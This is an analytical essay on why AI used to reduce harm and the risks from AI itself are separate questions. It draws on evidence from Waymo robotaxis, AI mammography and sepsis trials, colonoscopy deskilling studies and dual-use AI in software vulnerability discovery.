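# AI as a Safety Tool and AI as a Source of Risk: Why the Two Questions Are Kept Apart

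## What is claimed, and in what sense of safety

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the general name for machines that perform functions people normally associate with human intelligence, such as reasoning and learning. A *narrow system* does one job, such as reading mammograms, the X-ray images in which doctors look for breast cancer. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. It can draft a letter or explain a contract, and some frontier models can also break into computer networks. Both kinds of AI come up in arguments about whether AI is safe.

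When somebody raises the dangers of the newest AI models, people often reply that AI saves lives, since it finds tumours, prevents crashes and spots software flaws before criminals can use them. This is a fair reminder that caution has downsides. Often, though, the speaker means it to settle the matter, as if the good done by an AI that reads mammograms answered worries about frontier models. Whether it can answer them depends on exactly what the speaker claims and what he or she means by safety.

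*AI for safety* means using an AI system to reduce some harm, such as missed cancers or road deaths. *Safety of AI* concerns whether AI systems themselves cause harm by failing, being misused, or acting against their users' intent. One machine can raise both questions. Replacing tired and drunk drivers with self-driving cars is AI for safety, while making sure that the cars recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle is safety of AI. A fleet of such cars could cut total crashes and still kill people in ways that no human driver would have.

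### Hazard, risk, baseline and net effect

Safety engineers, who worked on power stations and aircraft long before chatbots existed, agree on the basic terms. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should justify a claim that a frontier model is safe, defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm. *Risk* combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025), Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, gives the example of a car whose software misreads a "slow down" sign in fog. The misreading is the hazard. The size of the risk depends on how often the car meets such a sign in fog, whether a backup system catches the mistake, and how badly people get hurt when nothing does.

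An analyst can list the obvious hazards of the mammogram reader, an overlooked tumour and a false alarm, because the system has one job in one setting. Habli thinks this kind of analysis is feasible, though challenging, for narrow systems and much harder for general-purpose ones. Developers of general-purpose models often deliberately avoid fixing a purpose or context, and companies that deploy the models often lack the access to model and training data needed to estimate how likely harm is. Anyone who weighs the mammogram reader against the frontier model is therefore comparing measurable benefits with risk estimates that are still largely guesswork.

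Habli defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. Complete freedom from risk is rarely possible, so somebody has to judge what is acceptable. Habli's two tests, "to whom" and "given what else", allow benefits to be weighed against harms. A surgeon's incision is a harm, for example, but it is justified if the patient can expect to be better off for it. In Habli's account, though, the people who bear the risk, or representatives they trust, help judge whether the use of AI that exposes them to it is acceptable. A cancer patient's benefit from an AI mammogram reader does not obviously make the risk of AI-assisted hacking acceptable to a hospital.

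Two more terms are necessary for any sentence of the form "AI reduces harm". The *baseline* is what would happen without the AI system. The *net effect* is the harm that the system prevents minus the harm that it causes, both compared with the baseline:

net effect = harm prevented − harm caused

Suppose that radiologists working alone would miss 100 cancers in a year of screening. With the model's help, they catch 30 of those, but they overlook 10 others that they would have caught alone, because the model marked the images as clear and they trusted it. They now miss 80 cancers, 20 fewer than before. A manufacturer who advertised only the 30 would be accurate about the harm prevented but would mislead people about the net effect.

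The net effect depends on the baseline. If the hospital would otherwise have hired a second radiologist, the right comparison is with two radiologists, and the gain of 20 might shrink to nothing. Habli warns against the related mistake of treating clinicians' past performance, taken out of context, as the main benchmark for a clinical system that will meet new situations. The net effect also doesn't show who gains and who loses. The 10 women whose cancers went unseen are not among the 30 whom the model helped.

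### Three claims that sound alike

The sentence "AI makes people safer" can express claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that AI *can reduce some harms*. One sound study of one system in one setting is enough to establish it, and people who worry about AI mostly accept it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, discusses at length how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could severely harm humanity. It defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the top one percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper also has several pages on what AGI could do for medicine and schooling.

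A stronger claim is that AI *reduces harm on balance*. No single trial can show this. Anyone who makes the claim has to specify which systems and what period it covers, and find a way to add up harms as different as a missed tumour, a stolen database and a lost job. The total also has to include harms that have not happened yet, weighted by their likelihood. In another invented example, a yearly chance of one in a thousand that an accident kills a million people amounts to an average of 1,000 deaths a year, although the actual toll would be zero in nearly every year. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": developers have to prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would make them possible. A clean record is therefore decent evidence about the systems that produced it, but much weaker evidence about the next, more capable system.

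The strongest claim is that because AI reduces harm, concern about its risks does not justify slowing it down or regulating it. Good trial results, however many, cannot establish this. The claim needs evidence about what a particular rule would stop, for how long, and what people would have done without the rule. For example, proof that banning machine learning in hospitals would cause deaths is not evidence against requiring frontier models to be tested for hacking ability before release.

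In conversation, a speaker challenged on policy can fall back on "but surely you accept that it finds cancers", get a yes, and carry on as if the yes had been about policy. The position of Shah and colleagues is a useful check on this. They believe that the benefits of AGI outweigh the risks, "provided appropriate precautionary measures are taken". Because their claim depends on precaution, it cannot serve as a reason to do without it. They also oppose making safety the only goal. They point out that this goal would be easy to meet by never building AGI, but the world would then lose any benefits the technology might have brought.

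### The argument as numbered premises

The legal scholar John McGinnis offers a better defence of the policy claim. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the case for an international obligation to regulate AI, presents his argument and replies to it. McGinnis holds that regulation will hinder progress that brings extraordinary benefits. He considers these benefits certain, whereas there is no consensus that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or equally permanent ruin. Critics who reason this way conclude that regulation aimed at the existential threat should wait until regulators know more.

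The reasoning does not have to be about extinction. In a general form it runs:

1. AI systems reduce harm in some domains.
2. The reduction survives a count of the harms the systems cause.
3. Precaution about AI would forgo that reduction.
4. The reduction forgone exceeds the harm that precaution prevents.

Conclusion: the precaution is unjustified.

"Precaution" can mean anything from one extra test before release to a worldwide halt. The argument against precaution may hold against a halt but not against an extra test, so it has to be assessed separately for each proposal.

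Premise (1) is the weak claim from before. Premise (2) is a claim about net effect, but it is more modest than "AI reduces harm on balance" because it concerns only the systems covered by premise (1). Trials can therefore confirm it without measuring the effects of all AI. They need to measure the mistakes people make by relying on the software as well as the software's accuracy.

Premise (3) is affected by the fact that the mammogram reader and the frontier model are different machines. If a rule for frontier models leaves the mammogram reader alone, it gives up none of the reader's cancer detections. The benefit is then *separable* from the risk, and the premise is false for that rule. The premise is more plausible when the same model does both the protective and the dangerous work.

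Premise (4) compares two quantities, and it is probably the hardest of the four to establish or refute. McGinnis's contrast between certain benefits and speculative risks does not establish it, because a sure gain can be smaller than an unlikely loss if the loss is large enough. The benefits that a new rule would delay are also at least partly forecasts, since they include cures and inventions that nobody has produced yet. People who fear catastrophe cannot refute the premise just by describing one. They need some estimate of how likely it is and how much less likely the proposed rule would make it.

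Besides the four premises, the conclusion needs an assumption that most people would grant without noticing. It assumes that a precaution is justified only if the harm it prevents outweighs the benefits it forgoes, which is the principle of cost-benefit analysis. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* distinguishes this from cost-effectiveness, the term the United Nations climate convention uses when it deals with precaution. A government that looks for cost-effective measures takes its goal as given and finds the cheapest way to reach it. If it has decided that no company may expose the public to a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass death, it can accept all four premises and keep its rule. Defenders of the argument have a serious reply, which is that deaths from a delayed treatment matter as much as deaths from an accident, and a government that refuses to count them is still making a choice that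 affects whether those people die.

### What "AI safety" covers

Some of the confusion comes from the field's name, "AI safety", which sounds as if it covers anything to do with AI and safety. People who work in the field use the term more narrowly, but they disagree about what it covers.

In *Alignment and safety part one what is AI safety*, a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) writes that researchers who feared human extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an attempt to make their concern respectable by grouping it with problems like preventing self-driving car crashes. The attempt succeeded to the point that some of them later needed a new phrase, "AI existential safety", for their original concern. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than a decade, told the journalist Reed Albergotti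 that he would prefer separate names for "having AIs not kill everyone" and for getting banks to make fair loans (Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*).

Other definitions of safety cover different harms. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits the term to unintended harm, so a criminal's use of a frontier model to break into a network is a security problem, not a safety problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by contrast, has chapters on both cyberattacks and the labour market. Some researchers equate safety with a system doing what its developers intended. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects that a system can fully meet a well-meant specification and still do harm, which seems right.

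In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. These harms range from unfair loan decisions to human extinction. They reject the Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field wholly or mainly to disasters from future systems, and the Engineering Conception, which limits it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

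Harding and Kirk-Giannini give two arguments for the broad definition. First, a definition should explain why the field's central projects belong together. Much of that work, such as research on how models process information internally, is done on present-day systems and has no special tie to catastrophe. Language models also produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text in their training data. The Engineering Conception would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power. Second, they imagine three research communities, each using a different definition, and argue that the one that picks projects purely by how much harm they are expected to prevent will prevent the most. This is nearly true by construction, and it leaves open whether a real community that adopted the broad definition would choose so well. To readers who fear that work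 on catastrophe would lose priority, they reply that it would keep its priority if it prevented enough harm, though they suspect it would not.

Even this broad definition leaves out work that matters to the argument about AI's benefits. Using AI to find tumours is not AI safety research in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's sense, because AI did not cause the tumours, though research on why radiologists trust the model when it is wrong would qualify. They also exclude work on AI systems that help people flourish, and they doubt that a looser definition could be coherent, because its projects would no longer share an aim.

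If "AI safety" covered every harm that AI could prevent or cause, it would include better weather forecasts and most useful software. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces how the meaning has already grown from injury, damage to property and damage to the environment to include injustice, extinction and low mood, and warns that the word stops being useful in practice if everything is a safety issue. All these additions are harms that AI might cause. Adding the harms it might prevent would be a bigger change, because any gain in a model's general ability could then pass for a gain in safety. Fearnley and Habli mention an existing word for this, "safetywashing". A company could report its best year for AI safety because of its medical products, in the same year that criminals used its frontier model to rob a bank. The policy claim would then seem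 established even though nobody had defended premises (3) and (4).

The two questions overlap in one case, when the harm that an AI system reduces is itself caused by AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes, lists among its priorities AI tools that favour defenders against cyberattack by helping them patch weaknesses faster. Shah and colleagues also count using AI to strengthen society's defences as a way of limiting misuse. Such a tool is AI for safety, and where the attackers are using AI too, building it is also AI safety research on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition.

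## Evidence from roads and hospitals

Roads and hospitals are the best places to test the first two premises of the argument against precaution, because police officers and doctors have counted crashes, tumours and deaths for decades. Many studies support premise (1), that AI reduces some harms, but far fewer can settle premise (2), that AI prevents more harm than it causes.

A hospital manager who is offered software that detects a disease can learn very little from the company's accuracy figure. She needs a fair baseline, which here is her own doctors working without the software, and an outcome that matters to patients. Finding more tumours helps only if the patients who have them then do better, and some tumours grow so slowly that finding them leads to unnecessary surgery. The study must also include enough cases to rule out chance, which is difficult when the harm is rare. Even then,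 the software's effect depends on how the whole hospital responds to it, including the nurse who ignores an alarm that has been wrong ten times that night. The most useful study therefore compares what happens to patients treated with the software in place and patients treated without it.

### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs a taxi service with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

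| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

These rates work out to about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and about 180 injury crashes where they would have had just over 1,000. Those gaps are too large to be explained by luck. The usual 95% interval around a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction in serious crashes is probably between 85 and 99 percent. The range for all injury crashes is narrower, roughly 79 to 85 percent.

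The gains differ by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404, and injury crashes with pedestrians fell by 93 percent. Rear-end crashes fell by only about half, probably because software can do little about an inattentive driver behind the car.

The human crash rates come from police crash records and estimates of distance driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's analysts count only passenger vehicles on surface streets. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. They also raise the human injury figures to allow for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. They make no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which, if anything, makes human drivers look safer than they are.

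Waymo did this analysis of its own product, so it deserves close scrutiny, but three things make it more credible than most corporate safety claims. The crash counts come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires from every operator of driverless cars, and anyone can download them and repeat the calculations. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to 56.7 million miles of driving in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police records and found 92 percent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

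The Swiss Re study also used a harder baseline, human drivers in recent cars with modern driver assistance, and the reduction in injury claims was still 90 percent. Sober, attentive drivers would be an even harder baseline, but nobody has good data on how many miles they drive, so the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow driverless cars, but a careful driver deciding whether to sell her own car should expect a smaller gain.

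The effect of robotaxis on safety also depends on what the rides replace. A robotaxi trip that replaces a walk or a bus ride puts another car on the road and adds some risk. Waymo's injury crash rate is about 18 percent of the human rate, so the service reduces injury crashes if more than about 18 percent of its total miles, including those driven empty between passengers, replace ordinary human driving. Even a small amount of new traffic adds crashes if it replaces no human driving, so Waymo is using the wrong test when it argues that overall traffic would have to grow by more than 80 percent before its service did net harm. Most of its customers would presumably have driven or taken a cab, so the share of its miles that replace human driving is probably well above 18 percent.

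### How many miles would show fewer deaths

The category of serious injury or death combines two outcomes, and Waymo reports no separate result for deaths because its 271 million miles are too few for a statistically significant one. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock showed why so many miles can be too few.

Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or r = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. If a driverless fleet were exactly as deadly as human drivers, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be

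(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

A researcher who wants 95% confidence that the fleet is safer needs this chance to be 5 percent or less, so that a clean record would be a surprise from a fleet no better than people. That requires rn to be at least ln 20, which is about 3.0. The fleet therefore needs

n = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

with no deaths at all. Waymo's total for June 2026 falls just short of this.

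The 275 million mile figure assumes no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Even a fleet that killed people at one fifth of the human rate would have only a 55 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Smaller improvements are much harder to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet 20 percent safer than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of proving it. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so proving the same improvement in injuries would take 161 million miles. This is why Waymo's injury figures are solid but its effect on deaths is still uncertain.

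The benchmark death rate changes over time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022. At that rate, 224 million miles without a death would be enough to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a lower death rate. Both figures are based on all American roads and vehicles, including freeways and motorcycles. The right benchmark for a city taxi is the death rate of cars on city streets, which could be higher or lower.

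Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from a company's simulation of its own software. The simulation also covers only crashes that human drivers had, so it cannot reveal new kinds of fatal mistake that the software might make.

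Kalra and Paddock drew the conclusion that no developer could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release. They imagined 100 test cars running day and night, which would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo got there faster by putting thousands of cars on public streets with paying passengers. The public bore the risk while the evidence built up. That seems to have turned out well for injuries, but nobody could have shown it beforehand by counting crashes. (RAND later modelled whether early release saves lives overall, which is a question of weighing.)

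### Recalls and what crash rates leave out

Waymo had repeated trouble with regulators in the same year that its figures looked best. In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software update because they sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing. Schools in Austin documented 19 violations. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in one of them the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the installation. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has had no citations since March. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo car struck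 a child near a school in Santa Monica.

Freeways caused a second set of problems. In June 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis after several had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It happened again, and in November California barred the cars from its freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country and issued two more recalls, one for closed lanes and one for how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The two recalls covered all 4,488 vehicles in the fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

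These incidents do not refute the crash figures, which exclude most of them. Passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone is not a crash, and the comparison leaves out freeways. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records of human crashes omit vehicles that made no contact. If a Waymo car made two other drivers swerve into each other, the published rates would not include that crash.

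When one person misunderstands a police officer's signal, other drivers are still likely to get it right, but a fault in Waymo's software is present in every car. The fleet's average safety record over hundreds of millions of miles can look excellent even if the software has a fault that is dangerous only in rare situations. The average also pools many versions of the software, so it gives only indirect evidence about the latest one. These limits don't cancel the benefit of hundreds of avoided injuries, but they explain why a regulator can accept the figures and still order a fix.

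### Mammograms in Sweden

Medicine has randomised trials, which road safety mostly lacks. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Sweden. In the other group, AI software decided whether one or two radiologists should read it and marked suspicious areas for them. Double reading is a tougher comparison than a single tired doctor, and the trial tests the software together with the people who use it.

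Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the woman's next appointment, or within two years if that screening was her last. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

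The trial was designed to test whether AI screening was more than 20 percent worse than standard screening. The upper end of the confidence interval is 1.18, which narrowly rules this out. The interval also includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Some coverage left out this uncertainty. For example, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* said that AI support cuts later diagnoses by 12 percent, based on the ratio of 0.88.

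The gains are clearer in breast cancer screening. AI-supported screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent with standard reading, without raising more false alarms. Radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. In a country short of radiologists, the time saved may be the biggest benefit, provided hospitals use it for other patients.

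The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, or 76 more, yet the number of interval cancers fell by only about 11. Some of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at a later screening, when they were bigger and harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up is too short to show how many belong to each group. Even so, the trial is good evidence for a modest version of premise (2), that radiologists with this software served their patients about as well as two radiologists without it, and possibly better, with much less work.

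### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and it kills many hospital patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 percent rise in mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes the electronic records software that many American hospitals use, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals began using it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan reported that the model had missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis in their hospital.

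Other hospitals got very different results. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. A coin toss scores 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations of the first version.

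*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists *leakage* among the likely reasons why the first version of Epic's sepsis model did worse in independent tests than in Epic's own. Leakage happens when the data used to build or test a model contain clues that would not be available, or would not be useful, at the moment of prediction. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score rose when a doctor who suspected sepsis ordered them. In a test on old records, the model seems to have predicted the illness, but on the ward the alert comes when the doctor already suspects it.

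Wong and colleagues tested the second version, which Epic released in 2022, on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. It outperformed the first version at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. When it predicted sepsis correctly, the alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, depending on the site. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

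Even the better model produces mostly false alarms. Wong and colleagues set the alarm at each site to catch 60 percent of cases. At Michigan, about 41 in every 1,000 patients in the analysis developed sepsis, and the alarm caught about 25 of them. It also went off for about 163 of the 959 patients without sepsis, so roughly seven in eight alarms were false. Staff would have to check between 24 and 69 alerts to find each patient who will become septic within the next four hours.

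Staff who answer that many false alarms learn to ignore them, which doctors call *alert fatigue*. The hospital can raise the alarm's threshold, but then it misses more cases. It can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, as Wong and colleagues suggest, and accept that a patient may get worse in that time. The alarm's benefit depends on how staff respond, which an accuracy study cannot measure. Wong and colleagues did not set out to show whether patients were treated sooner or survived more often.

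The test also excluded patients who became septic within their first hour, before a blood count was available. At Michigan these were 30 percent of all sepsis cases. The alarm caught 60 percent of the remaining cases, or about 42 percent of the total. Staff may well have spotted many of the others unaided, but a hospital that bought the software as a safety net should know about this gap in its coverage.

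### Colonoscopists after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths that could turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Trials have consistently found that doctors detect more *adenomas*, a common precancerous growth, with it. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, warns that much of the gain is in tiny growths and that nobody yet knows whether finding them prevents cancer deaths. Doctors using AI also removed 39 percent more hyperplastic polyps, which adds procedures and laboratory costs without preventing cancer.

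*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI into routine practice. To measure how the doctors performed without the software, the study compared only colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

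If AI was the cause, the doctors had come to rely on it and had lost some of their skill at spotting growths. But the study was not randomised, so something else could have changed. For instance, doctors might have started reserving the software for patients they expected to have growths, leaving patients less likely to have them in the unassisted group. The result held after statistical adjustment for known differences, but adjustment cannot account for differences that nobody recorded.

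A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after its removal. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. After adjustment for differences between patients, their last figure was no different from the first, so using the software had led to no lasting gain or loss of skill.

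The Polish and Norwegian results are less contradictory than they look. Norway's registry excludes growths under 5 millimetres, which are the ones AI helps most with, so doctors could get worse at spotting them without any effect on the Norwegian measure. Both studies are also statistically compatible with a modest loss of skill, larger than zero but smaller than the headline Polish figure. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) hints at the opposite effect. It found that trainees who had learned with AI later did better on their own, but it included only six doctors. Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore plausible but unproven. It seems safer to say that the experienced Norwegian doctors got no measurable help from the software.

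If the Polish result is right, whether a clinic benefits from AI depends on how often the clinic uses it. Suppose that AI raises a doctor's detection rate by 6 percentage points when it is on, and that relying on it lowers her rate by 6 points when it is off. The clinic gains only if the software runs in more than half of her procedures. A clinic that uses it in every room all day would find considerably more growths until the system fails. A clinic with one machine for four rooms could find fewer growths than before it bought the machine, even though the machine works as advertised.

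### The ironies of automation

Long before these studies, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about people who run industrial plants. A designer automates a job because human operators make mistakes, then leaves the operators whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, this means watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

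Automation itself makes people bad at both taking over and watching. Operators lose the skill they need to take over because the machine now does the work that kept them in practice, and they have to take over when something unusual has made the job harder than normal. Watching is no easier, because hardly anybody can pay close attention for hours to a system that almost never fails. When the machine was installed because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator is also supposed to check decisions that he could not have made as well himself.

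*Overreliance* means accepting a machine's answer without really checking it. Alert fatigue is the opposite failure, in which a person stops paying attention to alarms because they go off too often. The same hospital can have both problems. Alarms for a rare condition tend to cause fatigue because they are usually false. A very accurate device encourages overreliance because it is usually right, so improving a device can make overreliance worse.

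Good design can avoid some of this. In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so radiologists kept some practice, although a two-year trial could not show how ten years of software markings would affect their skill. Waymo avoids the problem of the bored driver by having no driver. Its cars can still request information from a remote human agent in unclear situations, so a person still handles the unusual cases, as Bainbridge described. Cars that steer themselves but require the owner to watch the road and take over at any moment have both of the difficulties she identified.

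### What carries over from narrow systems

Premise (1) is true. Waymo's cars have prevented injuries on city streets, and that would stay true if every other use of AI turned out badly. Premise (2) holds for some systems and not for others, and knowing that a system is "AI" does not help predict which. It holds for Waymo's cars on surface streets, as measured by injuries. It also holds for AI-supported mammography, with good results for efficiency and less certain ones for health. Epic's first sepsis model did poorly in several independent tests. The second predicts sepsis better, but its effect on survival is unknown.

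The same product can perform differently in different places. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases with the second version of Epic's model, Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory, a hospital group in Atlanta, at 37. A hospital that copied the other's setting would either get far too many alarms or miss many cases. Similarly, Waymo's results on surface streets did little to predict its trouble at closed freeway lanes. Results for a narrow system in one place are evidence of how that system will perform in similar places, but a buyer elsewhere needs local tests.

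This evidence is harder to apply to frontier models. Waymo's analysts can compare its crash rate per mile with that of human drivers, because everybody agrees what a crash is and human drivers have a century-long record of them. A general-purpose model may write a school essay in one conversation and look for holes in a bank's network in the next. There is no natural unit of use, no record of how people did the whole range of tasks before, and no agreed list of harms to count. Researchers can and should run trials of particular uses, such as a chatbot that advises nurses, but even many good trials together would not show the model's net effect. By the same reasoning, the failings of a sepsis alarm are no evidence that frontier models will cause a catastrophe.

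Rare disasters are the hardest risks to assess from experience. As with road deaths, the lower the risk, the longer the record needed to confirm it. Ruling out a given yearly risk at 95% confidence requires a number of years without a bad event equal to about three divided by that risk. Showing from experience alone that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in a thousand would therefore take about 3,000 years without one, with the technology unchanged throughout. Kalra and Paddock faced a milder version of this problem with cars. They recommended that developers find other kinds of evidence, such as simulation and focused tests of hardware and software, and that regulators write rules they can revise as evidence comes in.

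## Cybersecurity and biology, where one capability protects and harms

A more accurate mammogram reader finds more cancers and makes fewer mistakes, so improving it raises the benefit and lowers the harm. But better software for finding security flaws in programs finds more of them for anyone who runs it, including criminals.

*Dual use* began as an export control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. In this debate it refers more exactly to a capability that serves both protection and attack, so that improving it for one purpose improves it for the other. Many things that can be used for harm don't meet this definition. For example, a robber can escape in a car with excellent brakes, but improving brakes does very little to help robbers.

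Dual use makes it hard to settle premise (2), the claim that harm still falls after counting the harms a system causes. As a mammogram reader becomes more skilled, it prevents more harm and causes less, since most of the harm it causes comes from errors. If its net effect, the harm prevented minus the harm caused, is positive today, it will probably be positive for a more accurate version. A more skilled dual-use system prevents more harm but also causes more, so its net effect can grow, shrink or change sign. Both amounts also depend on who has the system and who gets it first, which an accuracy test doesn't measure.

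Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw in wolfSSL, a library of security code that billions of devices use. The AI model that found the flaw also built a working attack, which would have let a criminal run a fake bank website that looked genuine. A working attack helps a tester prove that a flaw is serious. The work protected people because wolfSSL's maintainers have since fixed the flaw, but a criminal who did the same work before the fix could have used it to steal.

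### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Somebody has to find a flaw in a program, check that it is real, and report it to the program's maintainers, who then write and release a correction, called a *patch*. Users are no safer until they install it. When OpenAI extended its security programme, it acknowledged that "[v]ulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone" (ITPro, *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*).

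Attackers have less to do than defenders because they need only one flaw that works and don't have to wait for a volunteer to respond. They can also use the defenders' work, since a published patch reveals where the flaw was. In security, a *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists, and an *n-day* is one they exploit after its disclosure.

The *patch gap* is the delay between a patch's release and its installation. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, pointed to another delay that comes before it. A phone maker may build its software on another company's code, and that company can have a fix ready before the phone maker passes it on. Until then, the phone's owner has nothing to install.

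Defenders gain time early because they can scan their own code before releasing it, and an AI developer can give them a powerful model before everyone else gets it. Attackers gain time later, while users put off updates.

AI is likely to shorten the time a software flaw stays secret. Researchers who report a flaw customarily give its maintainers about 90 days before publishing the details. From January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, because a flaw that one model can find is one that another is increasingly likely to find too. Google's Project Zero will also move to 30 days, in stages, by January 2028. It now assumes that attackers can exploit a flaw almost as soon as the patch appears, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days,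 fixed or not* (2026).

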